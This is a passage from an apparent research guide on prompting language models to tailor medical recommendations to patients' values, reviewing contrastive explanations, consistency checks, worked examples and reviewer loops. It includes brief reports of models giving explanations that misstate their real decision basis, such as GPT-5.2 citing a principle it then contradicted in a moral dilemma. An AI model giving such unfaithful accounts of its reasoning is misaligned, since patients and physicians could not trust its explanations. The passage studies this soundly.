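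For the larger models, these implied values rose, as expected, when the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, or when the user had chosen expensive rooms before. They fell when the user was a student on a tight budget or had chosen cheap rooms. So models can adjust their trade-offs to a user without filling in a table. But their implied values were generally higher than those of the people in an earlier hotel study, and several small models gave unusable results, such as always picking the first room or preferring higher prices.

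*Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to apply particular weights to five attributes, then used logistic regression on their choices to confirm that they had learned those weights. The same method could test a decision matrix. A tester could give a model one patient's statement and many pairs of hypothetical treatments that vary in longevity, quality of life and cost. Regression on its choices would show the weights it applied. If these differ from the weights in its matrix, the matrix isn't a reliable account of how it chooses.

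The most direct solution is for the user to supply the weights, but many patients would struggle to say whether longevity should get a weight of 0.45 or 0.55. They could more easily answer a question about the point where the treatments tie. In the worked example, with the weight on cost held at 0.1, this happens when one point of quality of life is worth about 0.76 points of longevity. If a point of longevity stands for two months of life, and a point of quality of life for one more day a week when the patient feels well enough to go out, the physician can ask the patient whether she would give up about six weeks of life for that extra day each week. If she would give up more than that, the conservative treatment suits her better.

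## Asking what the model would recommend under opposite values

A decision matrix shows which weights would change the recommendation. Prompt writers can request similar information in words by asking the model what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values. This technique draws on two kinds of explanation that differ from an ordinary justification.

An ordinary justification for chemotherapy can be almost any point in its favour. A *contrastive explanation* is a reason for choosing chemotherapy rather than supportive care, so it must involve a difference between the two treatments. A *counterfactual explanation* is a description of a change that would have led to a different answer, such as "If she had put quality of life first, I would have recommended supportive care."

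The sentence "Because quality of life is important to you, I suggest chemotherapy with good control of nausea" can pass as a justification on its own. It looks much weaker if the model also recommends chemotherapy to a woman who wants as much time as possible. Writing both recommendations might therefore lead a model to identify a different treatment that better fits the value of quality of life. This should help most when the model has failed to work out what the value implies, and less when it has a strong default recommendation.

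### The wording of the pilot's prompt

In the Medicaid pilot, Basu added the request to the end of the user's message. It begins "After your recommendation, add" and introduces a new JSON field with the instruction "Explain what you would recommend differently if this patient had the OPPOSITE values". Because the model writes the contrast after its recommendation, the text of the contrast can't affect the recommendation, but the request still could because it is in the prompt. GPT-5.2's scores moved slightly more with this prompt, but no more often in the predicted direction.

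The instruction ends with "How would your recommendation change and why?", which presupposes a change. In the pilot's cardiology case, the recommendation may stay the same. The pilot also used this prompt in the control condition, which gave GPT-5.2 no values to reverse. Any values it made up there could have affected the control score.

### Where to put the contrast

| Order | What it can change | What it can only reveal |
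|---|---|---|
| Contrast after the choice | The recommendation, but only through the request in the prompt | What the model claims it would recommend to the other patient |
| Contrast before the choice | The recommendation, because the model has already written about both patients | Whether the model connects each value to a different option |
| Two separate runs with opposite values | Neither recommendation, unless software acts on the comparison | What the model recommends to each patient |

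The pilot tested only the first order. A prompt for the second could use these fields:

```
"if_quality_of_life_first": the option you would recommend
"if_longest_life_first": the option you would recommend,
  which may be the same one
"recommendation": the option for this patient
```

If the first two fields name different treatments and the recommendation matches the wrong one, software can catch the contradiction. But the two fields are poor evidence of what the model would recommend to the other patient, because it writes them together and a template with two fields may encourage two different answers.

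Separate runs avoid this problem because neither answer can influence the other. The tester sends the same prompt twice, changing only the patient's statement. Comparing the answers does not improve them by itself, but software can use the comparison, as the weighted voting in the triage experiments did.

The runs need separate sessions because earlier text can affect later answers. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had seven open models answer a question, rewrite it so that their answer would change to a given target, and answer the rewritten version. When Llama-3.3-70B predicted people's incomes, it gave the target answer to 67% of its rewritten questions in a fresh session and to 99% when the earlier exchange was still in its input. On decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, the earlier exchange lowered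 the rate from 90% to 77%. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation can therefore make a model look more or less consistent than it is.

### The paired-run consistency check

Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy to the woman who wants as much time as possible, and adds, "If she put quality of life first, I would recommend supportive care, because side effects would fill most of the extra months." The contrast is sensible, and a physician reading it would probably conclude that the model bases its advice on the patient's values.

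A tester then opens a new session with the same medical facts and replaces the user's statement with "Quality of life matters more to me than length of life." The model recommends chemotherapy with good control of nausea. When asked earlier what it would recommend under this opposite value, the model correctly described what the value implies but wrongly predicted its own advice.

The *paired-run consistency check* compares the claim with the second run. Let $R(v)$ be the option the model recommends to a patient who states value $v$, and let $R(v')$ be its recommendation, in a separate session, to a patient who states the opposite value $v'$. Let $C(v)$ be the option that the model, while advising the patient with value $v$, claims it would recommend under $v'$. The model passes if

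$$C(v)=R(v')$$

With two options, there are four possible results:

| The model's claim | Both runs give the same option | The runs give different options |
|---|---|---|
| Its advice would stay the same | Pass, though the advice may be value-insensitive | Fail: the claim understates the value's effect |
| Its advice would change | Fail: the claim overstates the value's effect | Pass, though the change may be in the wrong direction |

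Passing shows that the model accurately described what it would recommend, but not that its advice was good. A model that recommends chemotherapy to both women, and says that it would, passes every time. The tester still has to judge whether the women should have received different advice.

One pair of runs isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this objection to tests that treat a single output as definitive evidence about an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) offer a workable rule in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt and measured how often a particular behaviour occurred. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved that rate by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as having no effect if it moved the rate by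 15 points or less, and left out the cases in between.

Suppose the model recommends chemotherapy in 29 of 30 runs to the woman who wants as much time as possible, and in 26 of 30 to the woman who puts quality of life first. The rates differ by 10 points, so under this rule the claim that the advice would reverse is false. If the second figure were 6 of 30, the rates would differ by 77 points and the claim would hold. The wide gap between the two thresholds is useful because the rates can differ by chance alone. When a model is evenly split between two treatments, two sets of 30 runs differ by about 10 points on average.

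The tester should compare the recommended treatments and ignore the wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader can infer from an explanation what a text should contain, but not its exact words. The comparison is simple if the model picks from a fixed list of treatments.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a model understated what would change its answer. In a moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle still favoured continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

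### Whether models can predict a change in their answer

The question closest to the pilot's is whether a specific edit would change the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues put it to two models, both without intermediate reasoning. In some cases, a user gave an opinion on whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, then asked the model. In others, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. Each model saw its own reply and predicted whether removing the opinion or hint would change its answer. The researchers compared these predictions with the model's answers when the opinion or hint was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 also made predictions about both models from the same transcripts.

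| Who predicted | Opinion: said "yes" when the answer did / did not change | Hint: said "yes" when the answer did / did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never did. Their predictions about opinions contained no information, because each model gave the same reply whether or not the edit changed its answer. A model like Qwen3-8B would tell almost every patient that the opposite value would have changed its advice. Opus 4.8 did better in every comparison, so the transcripts contained information that the two Qwen models failed to use.

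Training improved these predictions, though it isn't a prompting technique. After training on tens of thousands of them, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in 82% of the opinion cases where its answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. A different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour equally well, so the gain probably came from learning how Qwen3-8B tends to behave rather than from special access to its own workings.

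### Whether models can find the change themselves

A harder task is to find an edit that would change the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models used two to four facts to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. They then had to change those facts to flip their prediction. The researchers had already collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

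When models were prompted for any change that would flip the prediction, their edits on the income task worked 97% of the time on average. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 proposed the largest house the task allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When models were prompted for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found the smallest change only 15% of the time on average.

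Unstable predictions don't explain most of these failures. On the income task, 91% of Llama-3.3-70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate on the house task only from 21% to 23%.

An opposite value is usually far from the point where the recommendation should switch. A model may correctly predict that its advice would differ for someone who wants to live as long as possible, whatever the side effects, yet be unable to identify how much more the patient would have to care about longevity before the advice changed. In the time trade-off example, the switch came where a month with side effects was worth about 0.56 of a good month. A physician should know that a patient whose own figure is 0.5 is close to that point.

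Success rates also vary with the task and the size of the model. In the experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, five of the seven models produced edits that worked 84% to 90% of the time on decisions such as loans and treatment, while the other two succeeded 33% and 37% of the time. On school mathematics problems, no model exceeded 13% when simply asked for an edit. When the prompt had the models first identify the parts of the problem behind their answer and then change only those, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 0% to over 70%, but the other six stayed at 10% or below. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that the success rate on film reviews rose from 4% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 89% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Editing a film review, for example by changing "dull" to "engaging", is much easier than finding the point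 at which a treatment stops being worthwhile.

### What explanations tell an observer

Even if a model can't reliably predict its own answers, its explanations may help someone else do so. Researchers use the term *counterfactual simulatability* for how well an observer who reads an explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed question. An early study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), found no relation between how plausible an explanation seemed and how well it helped people predict the model's answers.

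In the 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, 18 models made yes-or-no judgments on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explained them. Five other models predicted their answers to 7,000 related cases, with and without the explanations. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

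where $a$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, but they compared trained models making yes-or-no predictions, so the results don't directly conflict. Either way, a physician shouldn't rely on a contrast alone when running the opposite case takes one more call to the model.

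### Prompts to consider the opposite

Psychologists have long tried to reduce bias by asking people to consider why their judgment might be wrong. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, applied this idea to language models by asking "could you be wrong?" after they had answered. The models then pointed out errors, biases, contradictory evidence and alternatives that their first answers hadn't mentioned.

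This shows that a follow-up question can bring out relevant material, but listing objections doesn't by itself improve the decision. The question also challenges the conclusion, whereas the pilot's prompt reverses the patient's values. A model that reconsiders chemotherapy could find good arguments against it for both women and might then recommend supportive care to both. Its answers would have changed, but they would be no more sensitive to what either woman wants.

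### Values without a single opposite

"Quality of life matters more than length of life" has a fairly clear opposite because the two priorities can be swapped. But the opposite could mean that length of life matters slightly more or that only length of life matters. In the pilot's strong version, the patient wants the longest life even if the treatment burden and side effects are high.

Other values are harder to reverse. The opposite of needing a cheaper treatment is being unconcerned about cost, because nobody wants an expensive treatment for its own sake. Similarly, a patient who can manage a complicated plan may still prefer a simple one. In such cases, the patient with the opposite value has one fewer constraint, and the same recommendation may suit both patients. A model asked for the "OPPOSITE" has to choose an interpretation, and the reader may not know which one it chose. The prompt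 should therefore state the alternative values or have the model state them before giving the contrasting advice.

Testing is also harder when a patient states several values. Suppose a woman wants few side effects and needs to keep costs down, and both preferences favour supportive care. If a tester reverses only one preference, the other may be enough to keep the recommendation the same. Tested separately, neither value would then appear to matter, although reversing both would change the advice. Covering every combination takes four versions of the prompt for two values and eight for three, and each version needs repeated runs.

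For a patient whose values are close to the point where the recommendation would change, the most informative comparison is with someone whose values differ only slightly. Models did badly when asked to find such small changes themselves, so the tester should write a series of statements, from "I'd accept a few bad weeks for an extra year" to "I'd accept a year of bad weeks for one extra month", and run each one separately. The tester can then compare the point where the recommendation changes with the trade-off the patient says she would accept.

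## Giving worked examples of how values should change the answer

A tester who writes statements to find where a recommendation changes can also put them in the prompt, each with the recommendation it should lead to. This is *few-shot prompting*, which gives the model a few solved examples to follow in a new case. A prompt without examples is "zero-shot". *Few-shot calibration* uses examples to show how a stated value should change a recommendation.

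Worked examples should help a model that fails to work out what a value implies, because they show how to do so in a similar case. They might also weaken a model's strong tendency to give the usual advice by showing cases in which a patient's wishes overrode it.

### What an example can teach

The simplest thing a model can learn from a worked example is which option a value favours. If the prompt describes a cancer patient who put quality of life first and received supportive care, the model can infer that this value favours the gentler treatment in cases like hers.

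The size of the shift is harder to teach. If a patient can choose between 18 months with side effects on chemotherapy and 10 good months on supportive care, chemotherapy is better when a month with side effects is worth more than about 0.56 of a good month to her. If she values it at 0.7, she should have chemotherapy, which gives her the equivalent of 12.6 good months. If chemotherapy offered only 12 months, it would give her the equivalent of 8.4 good months, and supportive care would be better. A model that copied its answer from the first case to the second would be wrong, even though her values are the same. To teach size, a prompt needs examples on both sides of the point where the recommendation changes, with the arithmetic or reasoning behind each recommendation.

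An example can also show how to score an option without recommending one. For instance, rating "nausea most days and two hospital visits a week" as 3 out of 10 for quality of life gives the model a fixed point on the scale. The score doesn't depend on how much a patient cares about quality of life, so the same examples can be used for every user.

### The three rules in the pilot

For the few-shot prompt in the Medicaid pilot, Basu added three one-line rules to the system prompt: gentler, symptom-focused care for patients who put quality of life first, more aggressive care for those who put longevity first, and a simpler regimen for those who want to avoid burden. A final line told the model to reason the same way about the case at hand. These additions lengthened the average prompt by only 36 tokens. The prompt contained no worked examples, which would each include a case, a patient's statement,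 a choice between treatments and a reason.

The first two rules also reveal the test's expected answers, because they include the pilot's predicted changes in aggressiveness. For the patient who puts quality of life first, GPT-5.2 could match the prediction by reading "less aggressive" in its instructions and entering a lower number in the "aggressiveness_score" field, without changing the treatment or weighing anything. The third rule concerns treatment burden, for which the pilot's prediction was no change in aggressiveness.

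The rules don't cover the other six scored statements, which are about risk, cost and natural approaches. Better scores on those six would suggest that the model had learned something general about following patients' values, while better scores on the two covered statements could mean only that it had obeyed the rules. GPT-5.2's scores moved slightly more when the prompt included the rules, but no more of them moved in the predicted direction. Basu reports only averages for this prompt, so the extra movement could have come from either group of statements.

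Following the rules could also lead to bad advice. A patient with severe hip arthritis who puts quality of life first may do best with a hip replacement, the more aggressive option. If a worked example includes a reason ("supportive care, because side effects would fill most of the extra months"), the model could at least infer that the reason doesn't apply to a hip replacement.

### Example choices and example scores

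Adams and colleagues tested whether the content of the examples matters. In one comparison, the model read a description of the target values and chose a reply directly, with or without five examples of the correct choice for that target. In the other, the model scored the replies and code made the choice, with or without five scored examples. In both, the model generated one answer per question, using the most probable next word at every step.

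| Benchmark | Model | Choosing: without / with example choices | Change | Scoring: without / with example scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | Llama-3.2-3B | 50.1% / 49.4% | −0.7 | 53.2% / 55.1% | +1.9 |
| MIC | Mistral-7B | 54.1% / 53.7% | −0.4 | 55.8% / 56.2% | +0.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1% / 48.5% | −2.6 | 54.4% / 55.2% | +0.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 51.4% / 51.7% | +0.3 | 55.3% / 56.0% | +0.7 |

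The accuracies for choosing and scoring aren't directly comparable, because the choosing test used 50 or 60 sampled targets and the scoring test used every possible target, 3,125 for HelpSteer2 and 117,649 for MIC. The useful comparison is within each test, where example choices made little difference or lowered accuracy somewhat, and example scores raised it slightly each time.

These changes are small compared with the variation between targets, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 to 5.7 points. Which values a user held therefore mattered more than whether the prompt had examples. The averages are less uncertain than that spread might suggest. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of targets gives a standard error below 0.1 points for the scoring test, and Adams and colleagues conclude from such figures that the differences between their main methods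 are statistically significant.

All 3,125 HelpSteer2 targets use the same 500 prompts, so they aren't independent tests. For a single target, accuracy on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and averaging over more targets removes only part of that error. Some of it also cancels because the versions with and without examples answered the same prompts, but a gain of 0.4 or 0.8 points could still disappear with new prompts. All four changes were positive, which is the best sign that example scores help. If the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 16.

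Repeating the question sometimes helped more than adding examples. On MIC, taking the majority choice from five attempts without examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 50.1% to 55.1%. On HelpSteer2, it raised the score only from 51.1% to 52.0%.

One plausible reason a model learns more from scores than from choices is that a score isolates one attribute and shows what a high or low level of it looks like. A correct choice shows that one reply fits the target better than another, but the model has to work out which attributes were responsible. Adams and colleagues also made sure that the five scored examples covered every level of the attribute, so together they formed a rough scoring guide. Kitware (2025), their employer, describes using scored examples the same way in medical triage, for attributes such as favouring patients from one's own military unit.

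Both models in this comparison were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A larger model may learn more from a correct choice, or may need no example.

### Examples from the user's own decisions

The examples so far were the same for everyone with a given value. A system can instead ask a person to decide several cases and put those decisions in the prompt. The decisions might capture priorities that the person would struggle to state.

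*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) shows what collecting worked examples can involve. Participants discussed five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) with an agent built on GPT-4o. One scenario involved a sudden but treatable illness, such as an infection, and another involved a long decline that ended in a nursing home and raised worries about money and the burden of care. In each round, participants set out their preferences, made a decision and then discussed it with the agent, which gave its reasoning, a recommendation and a yes or no to CPR. Asking the same question about different illnesses can reveal when a person's answer changes.

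A related project, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, aims to learn how someone's priorities among longevity, comfort, independence and not being a burden shift between situations, and to apply those priorities to new situations. An early prototype's answers matched participants' answers 86.7% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if most people want CPR after a treatable infection, a system with no information about them could match most of their answers by always predicting CPR.

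Accuracy may also depend on how many decisions the model sees. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng had GPT-4 predict synthetic patients' choices between treatments from sample questions and answers. Accuracy was 53% with five samples and 64% with ten, and further samples added little. If each question offered two treatments, 53% is barely better than guessing, and five answers can distinguish at most $2^5=32$ kinds of patient.

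In Cheng's two main experiments, GPT-4 was correct about 70% of the time, which Cheng describes as comparable to surrogate decision makers, the relatives or others who decide for a patient who can't. That standard is reasonable for an unconscious patient but low for one who can be asked. The figure may also overstate how well GPT-4 learned individual values. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that earlier accuracy of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were homogeneous. When patients want much the same thing, a model can do well by learning what the group prefers.

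A system can estimate a user's weights from their past choices with ordinary statistics and apply the weights in code, as with a decision matrix, instead of putting the choices in the prompt. The estimates may still be poor if there are few choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined which AI responses people preferred in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from individual users. People showed stable differences in how much they cared about particular features. With short histories, however, estimates of one person's weights were hard to reproduce, and personal information improved the ranking of responses only slightly on average.

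### What a model may learn by mistake

A model can copy a feature of the examples that has nothing to do with values. If every example lists the gentler treatment second and gives it as the answer, the rule "choose the second option" fits the examples as well as "respect the patient's wish for fewer side effects".

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, though it tested the layout of the questions rather than copying from examples. Nine models chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed the preferred patient in up to 36% of the 14 pairs, depending on the model. Almost all the changes from this and similar edits occurred in pairs that differed in dependents, where the models showed no consistent preference.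 In another test, with no earlier questions in the input, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between young heavy drinkers and old light drinkers in the same health, and both picked whoever was labelled Patient A. Position seems to matter most when a model has no clear preference. Patients' values should also matter most in close decisions, so an accidental pattern could cause the most harm there.

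The choice of examples also matters. In the kidney experiments, each model normally answered all the questions in one conversation, so its earlier answers were in the input much as examples would be. With this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave drinking habits more importance than age, but when Dickerson and colleagues removed it, both models always preferred the younger patient. The earlier answers were the models' own rather than examples a designer had picked, but they show that previous cases in the input can change the importance a model gives to a value. Newer models may be steadier, since Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preference in all 14 pairs with or without the history.

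Average accuracy can hide how much predictions depend on the choice of examples. When Cheng randomized the sample questions, GPT-4's average accuracy hardly changed, from 70.5% to 69.9%, but its results varied more, with the 95% confidence interval widening from 4.4 to 6.0 points. Whether the prediction for a particular patient is right could depend on which examples were chosen.

Adams and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to select the training questions most similar in text to the new question as examples. For a cancer patient, this method would probably find other cancer cases. But patients with similar illnesses may not face similar trade-offs, and the nearest five cases might all involve patients who wanted chemotherapy. A prompt designer can prevent this by requiring some examples in which the same value leads to different answers and others in which different values lead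 to different answers.

The least studied risk is that the examples don't help with values they leave out. A model that has seen examples about quality of life may still ignore a patient's remark about cost, or may treat every preference as a reason for gentler care. Adams and colleagues supplied scored examples for the same attribute the model was about to score, so their results don't show whether examples help with other attributes. Even if a designer includes examples of every common value, patients can still raise another one, such as wanting to attend a daughter's wedding in June.

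### A pair that varies only the value

One way to reduce accidental patterns is to write the examples in pairs. In this invented pair, the medical facts are identical and only the patient's statement changes:

```
Case: A 50-year-old has had severe leg pain from a slipped disc for
eight weeks. Surgery usually relieves the pain within weeks but has a
small risk of complications. Physiotherapy usually takes several
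months and avoids that risk. After a year, pain is about the same
with either.
```

Statement A is "I need to get back to work soon, and I accept the risk of an operation." It implies that a faster recovery is worth the added risk, so the recommendation is surgery.

Statement B: "I'd rather avoid an operation, even if recovery takes
much longer."
What it implies: Several more months of pain are acceptable.
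Recommendation: Physiotherapy.
```

Age, diagnosis and expected results are the same in both examples, so they can't explain the different recommendations. Each example gives the implication before the recommendation, so a model that follows the format will write its reasoning first. The designer should also vary which treatment comes first in the case and which statement comes first in the pair.

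Two examples with different answers could suggest that every preference must change the advice, so a third can show a case where the preference should not. If the patient with the slipped disc suddenly loses control of her bladder, she may need urgent surgery to prevent permanent nerve damage. The model should recommend surgery even after Statement B, and explain why the usual alternative no longer offers what she wants.

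A tester can check whether the model relies on the patient's words or copies the examples by also running the pair of examples with the recommendations swapped, so that surgery is recommended for the patient who wants to avoid an operation. A model that relies on the patient's words should still give recommendations that fit them in new cases. If it starts recommending operations to people who want to avoid them, it is copying the examples, and its good results with the correct pair could have come from copying too.

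A tester can measure transfer by writing pairs for all but one value and testing the model on the missing one, repeating this with each value left out in turn. Testing a prompt with the same cases but no patient statements or recommendations would show how much of any gain came from the extra medical text alone. If the pairs improve advice only for the values they cover, a short definition of the user's own value may be more useful than a longer list of other people's values.

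## Adding a second pass that reviews the recommendation

Definitions, scoring tables and worked examples all aim to improve the model's first answer. *Second-pass review* allows for a wrong first answer and adds another model call to check it. A complete loop has four steps:

1. The model reads the case and the patient's statement and drafts a recommendation.
2. A further call compares the draft with the stated values and writes a critique.
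3. The model reads the critique and revises the draft.
4. A rule ends the loop, for example when a review finds nothing to change or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the first draft recommends chemotherapy with good nausea control to the woman who puts quality of life first. A useful critique would point out that she would spend most of the extra months with the side effects she wants to avoid, and the revision would recommend supportive care. A second pass should help when the model has missed what her value implies. It should help less when the error comes from a strong default in the model, because the reviewer may have the same default.

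Systems arrange the review in different ways. An "agent" here is a model with its own instructions.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What the review can add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The same model, usually in the same conversation | A second look at the same material |
| Auditor | A separate call with its own role | New instructions, and possibly new information or a different model |
| Debate | Several agents that read one another's answers and answer again | Other agents' arguments |
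| Panel | Several agents that each represent a different value | Considerations the first call left out |

### The auditor in the Medicaid pilot

Basu tested the auditor method, calling it "multi-agent deliberation". GPT-5.2 first made a recommendation with the ordinary prompt. A second prompt then assigned the role of "clinical ethics auditor", supplied the patient's statement and the recommendation, and asked how well the two aligned. The auditor replied in JSON with an alignment score from 1 to 5, a list of issues, and suggested modifications.

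Basu recorded these replies but never sent them back to the model that wrote the draft, so every recommendation in this arm was an unrevised draft from the baseline prompt. The arm couldn't have shown a benefit, and its unchanged averages aren't evidence about whether review followed by revision helps. Its reported token counts are close to the baseline's, so they probably leave out the auditor's call.

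Basu doesn't report the auditor's replies, though they could still be informative. A low alignment score for a recommendation that ignored the patient would show that GPT-5.2 can detect this problem even when it doesn't avoid it.

The audit prompt would need changes before anyone used it in a full loop. It has no place for the clinical case, so the auditor sees only what the draft repeats about the patient's condition and can't judge whether a gentler treatment is medically reasonable. The prompt also doesn't define the scores or set a threshold for revising the draft. In the control condition, the auditor has to check the draft against values that the patient never stated.

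### Self-correction without outside help

Early experiments were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, such as the result of running a program they had written. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models performed worse after a user challenged their answers. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that, in tests on social bias and toxic language, models tended to follow their own chain of thought over more helpful outside feedback, so a revision step can fail even when the critique is right.

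*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same question with 34 newer models and 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise their first answer up to four times, with no feedback, and could stop early. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. Some models improved more on law problems, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. This is mildly encouraging because legal problems, like clinical ones, often involve applying general principles to one person's circumstances.

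DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after its first attempt. In an example that Lee and colleagues quote, its later reasoning mostly confirmed that the existing solution was consistent. A model that rereads its chemotherapy recommendation could likewise confirm that the recommendation is consistent with its reasons, even if neither suits the patient. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may review their own work better.

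### Giving the reviewer a standard

The results changed when Lee and colleagues gave two of the models the full checklist, without marking which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. The models could revise when told what to look for. In another test, where the feedback covered only half of the checklist, the models addressed those items but still struggled with the others.

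Part of this gain probably came from the information in the checklists. For most problems, the researchers had language models write the criteria from a reference answer, so the criteria contained some of what a good answer should include. A patient's single sentence contains much less of that information, and it was already included in the first call. A reviewer has to turn that sentence into criteria specific enough to rule out an option, such as "no more than a few weeks of heavy side effects".

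Few experiments measure whether a review makes an answer fit a particular person. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes rewriting drafts for this purpose as "largely unexplored". The closest studies concern taste and writing style rather than decisions, except for PrefEval, a benchmark of stated preferences that includes a self-critic prompt.

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) used review to adapt stories to individual readers. Llama-3.3-70B first wrote a story without information about the reader. Another model call described the reader's taste from past ratings or choices, and a simulated reader turned that description into three to five criteria. The simulated reader then scored the story on each criterion, gave reasons and suggested changes, and the model revised the story. This cycle ran up to seven times.

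Fourteen graduate students each compared stories for four premises. They gave the stories revised using personal criteria an average score of 7.82 out of 10 and an average rank of 1.35. Stories revised using general criteria, such as coherence and surprise, had an average rank of 1.98. Stories written with the reader's history in the prompt but no review came last, at 2.67. The first two groups were both revised, so the gap between them suggests that the personal criteria mattered.

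In a larger comparison of long plots, a language model judged which story suited the reader better. The full method won 69% of the time against a version without explicit criteria, but only 51% against a version without the written description of the reader, so the criteria seem to have contributed more than the description. On short film synopses, removing the criteria did not change the average score. The judge was also unreliable. Its choice depended on the order of the two plots in about half the comparisons, and the researchers discarded those.

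The main result is partly due to the first draft lacking information about the reader. In another test, closer to Basu's setup, the first drafts already used the reader's preferences. The review still improved the long plots, according to the judge, but not the short synopses.

### New information or a different model

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a reviewer with less information has little to add. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything available to the first call, and $M$ a message produced from $C$, such as a draft. Then

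$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A draft can't contain more information about the correct answer than the material behind it. A reviewer that sees only the draft therefore can't outperform an ideal reader of the full case.

Unlike an ideal reader, a real model may fail to use the patient's statement in the first call, and a second call with the same material may correct the omission. The inequality also doesn't apply when the reviewer gets new information, such as the patient's answer to a follow-up question, a clinical guideline or a record of her earlier decisions.

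Using a different model as the reviewer could also help, because it could make different mistakes. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which Llama-3.1-8B drafted a new review in a user's style and a critic commented on its tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance. Both saw the same samples of the user's past reviews, along with other people's reviews of the same item. After each of five revisions, the critic kept whichever version seemed closer to the user. Another model scored the result by comparing it with the user's actual review.

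| Critic | Yelp | Goodreads | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same model as the writer | 0.521 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, a different model of similar size | 0.531 | 0.572 | 0.579 |
| GPT-5 mini, a stronger model | 0.590 | 0.610 | 0.614 |

The review helped even when the same model wrote and reviewed the recommendation. Switching to a different reviewer of similar size added another 0.010 to 0.018, but a second measure based on shared words favoured Llama over Qwen on two of the three datasets. The larger gains with GPT-5 mini could come from its greater ability, its different training or both. A clinic that can afford a stronger reviewer might do better to have that model write the recommendation.

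### Debate at equal cost

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. This uses far more computation than generating one answer, so debate should be compared with the majority choice among independent answers generated with about the same amount of computation.

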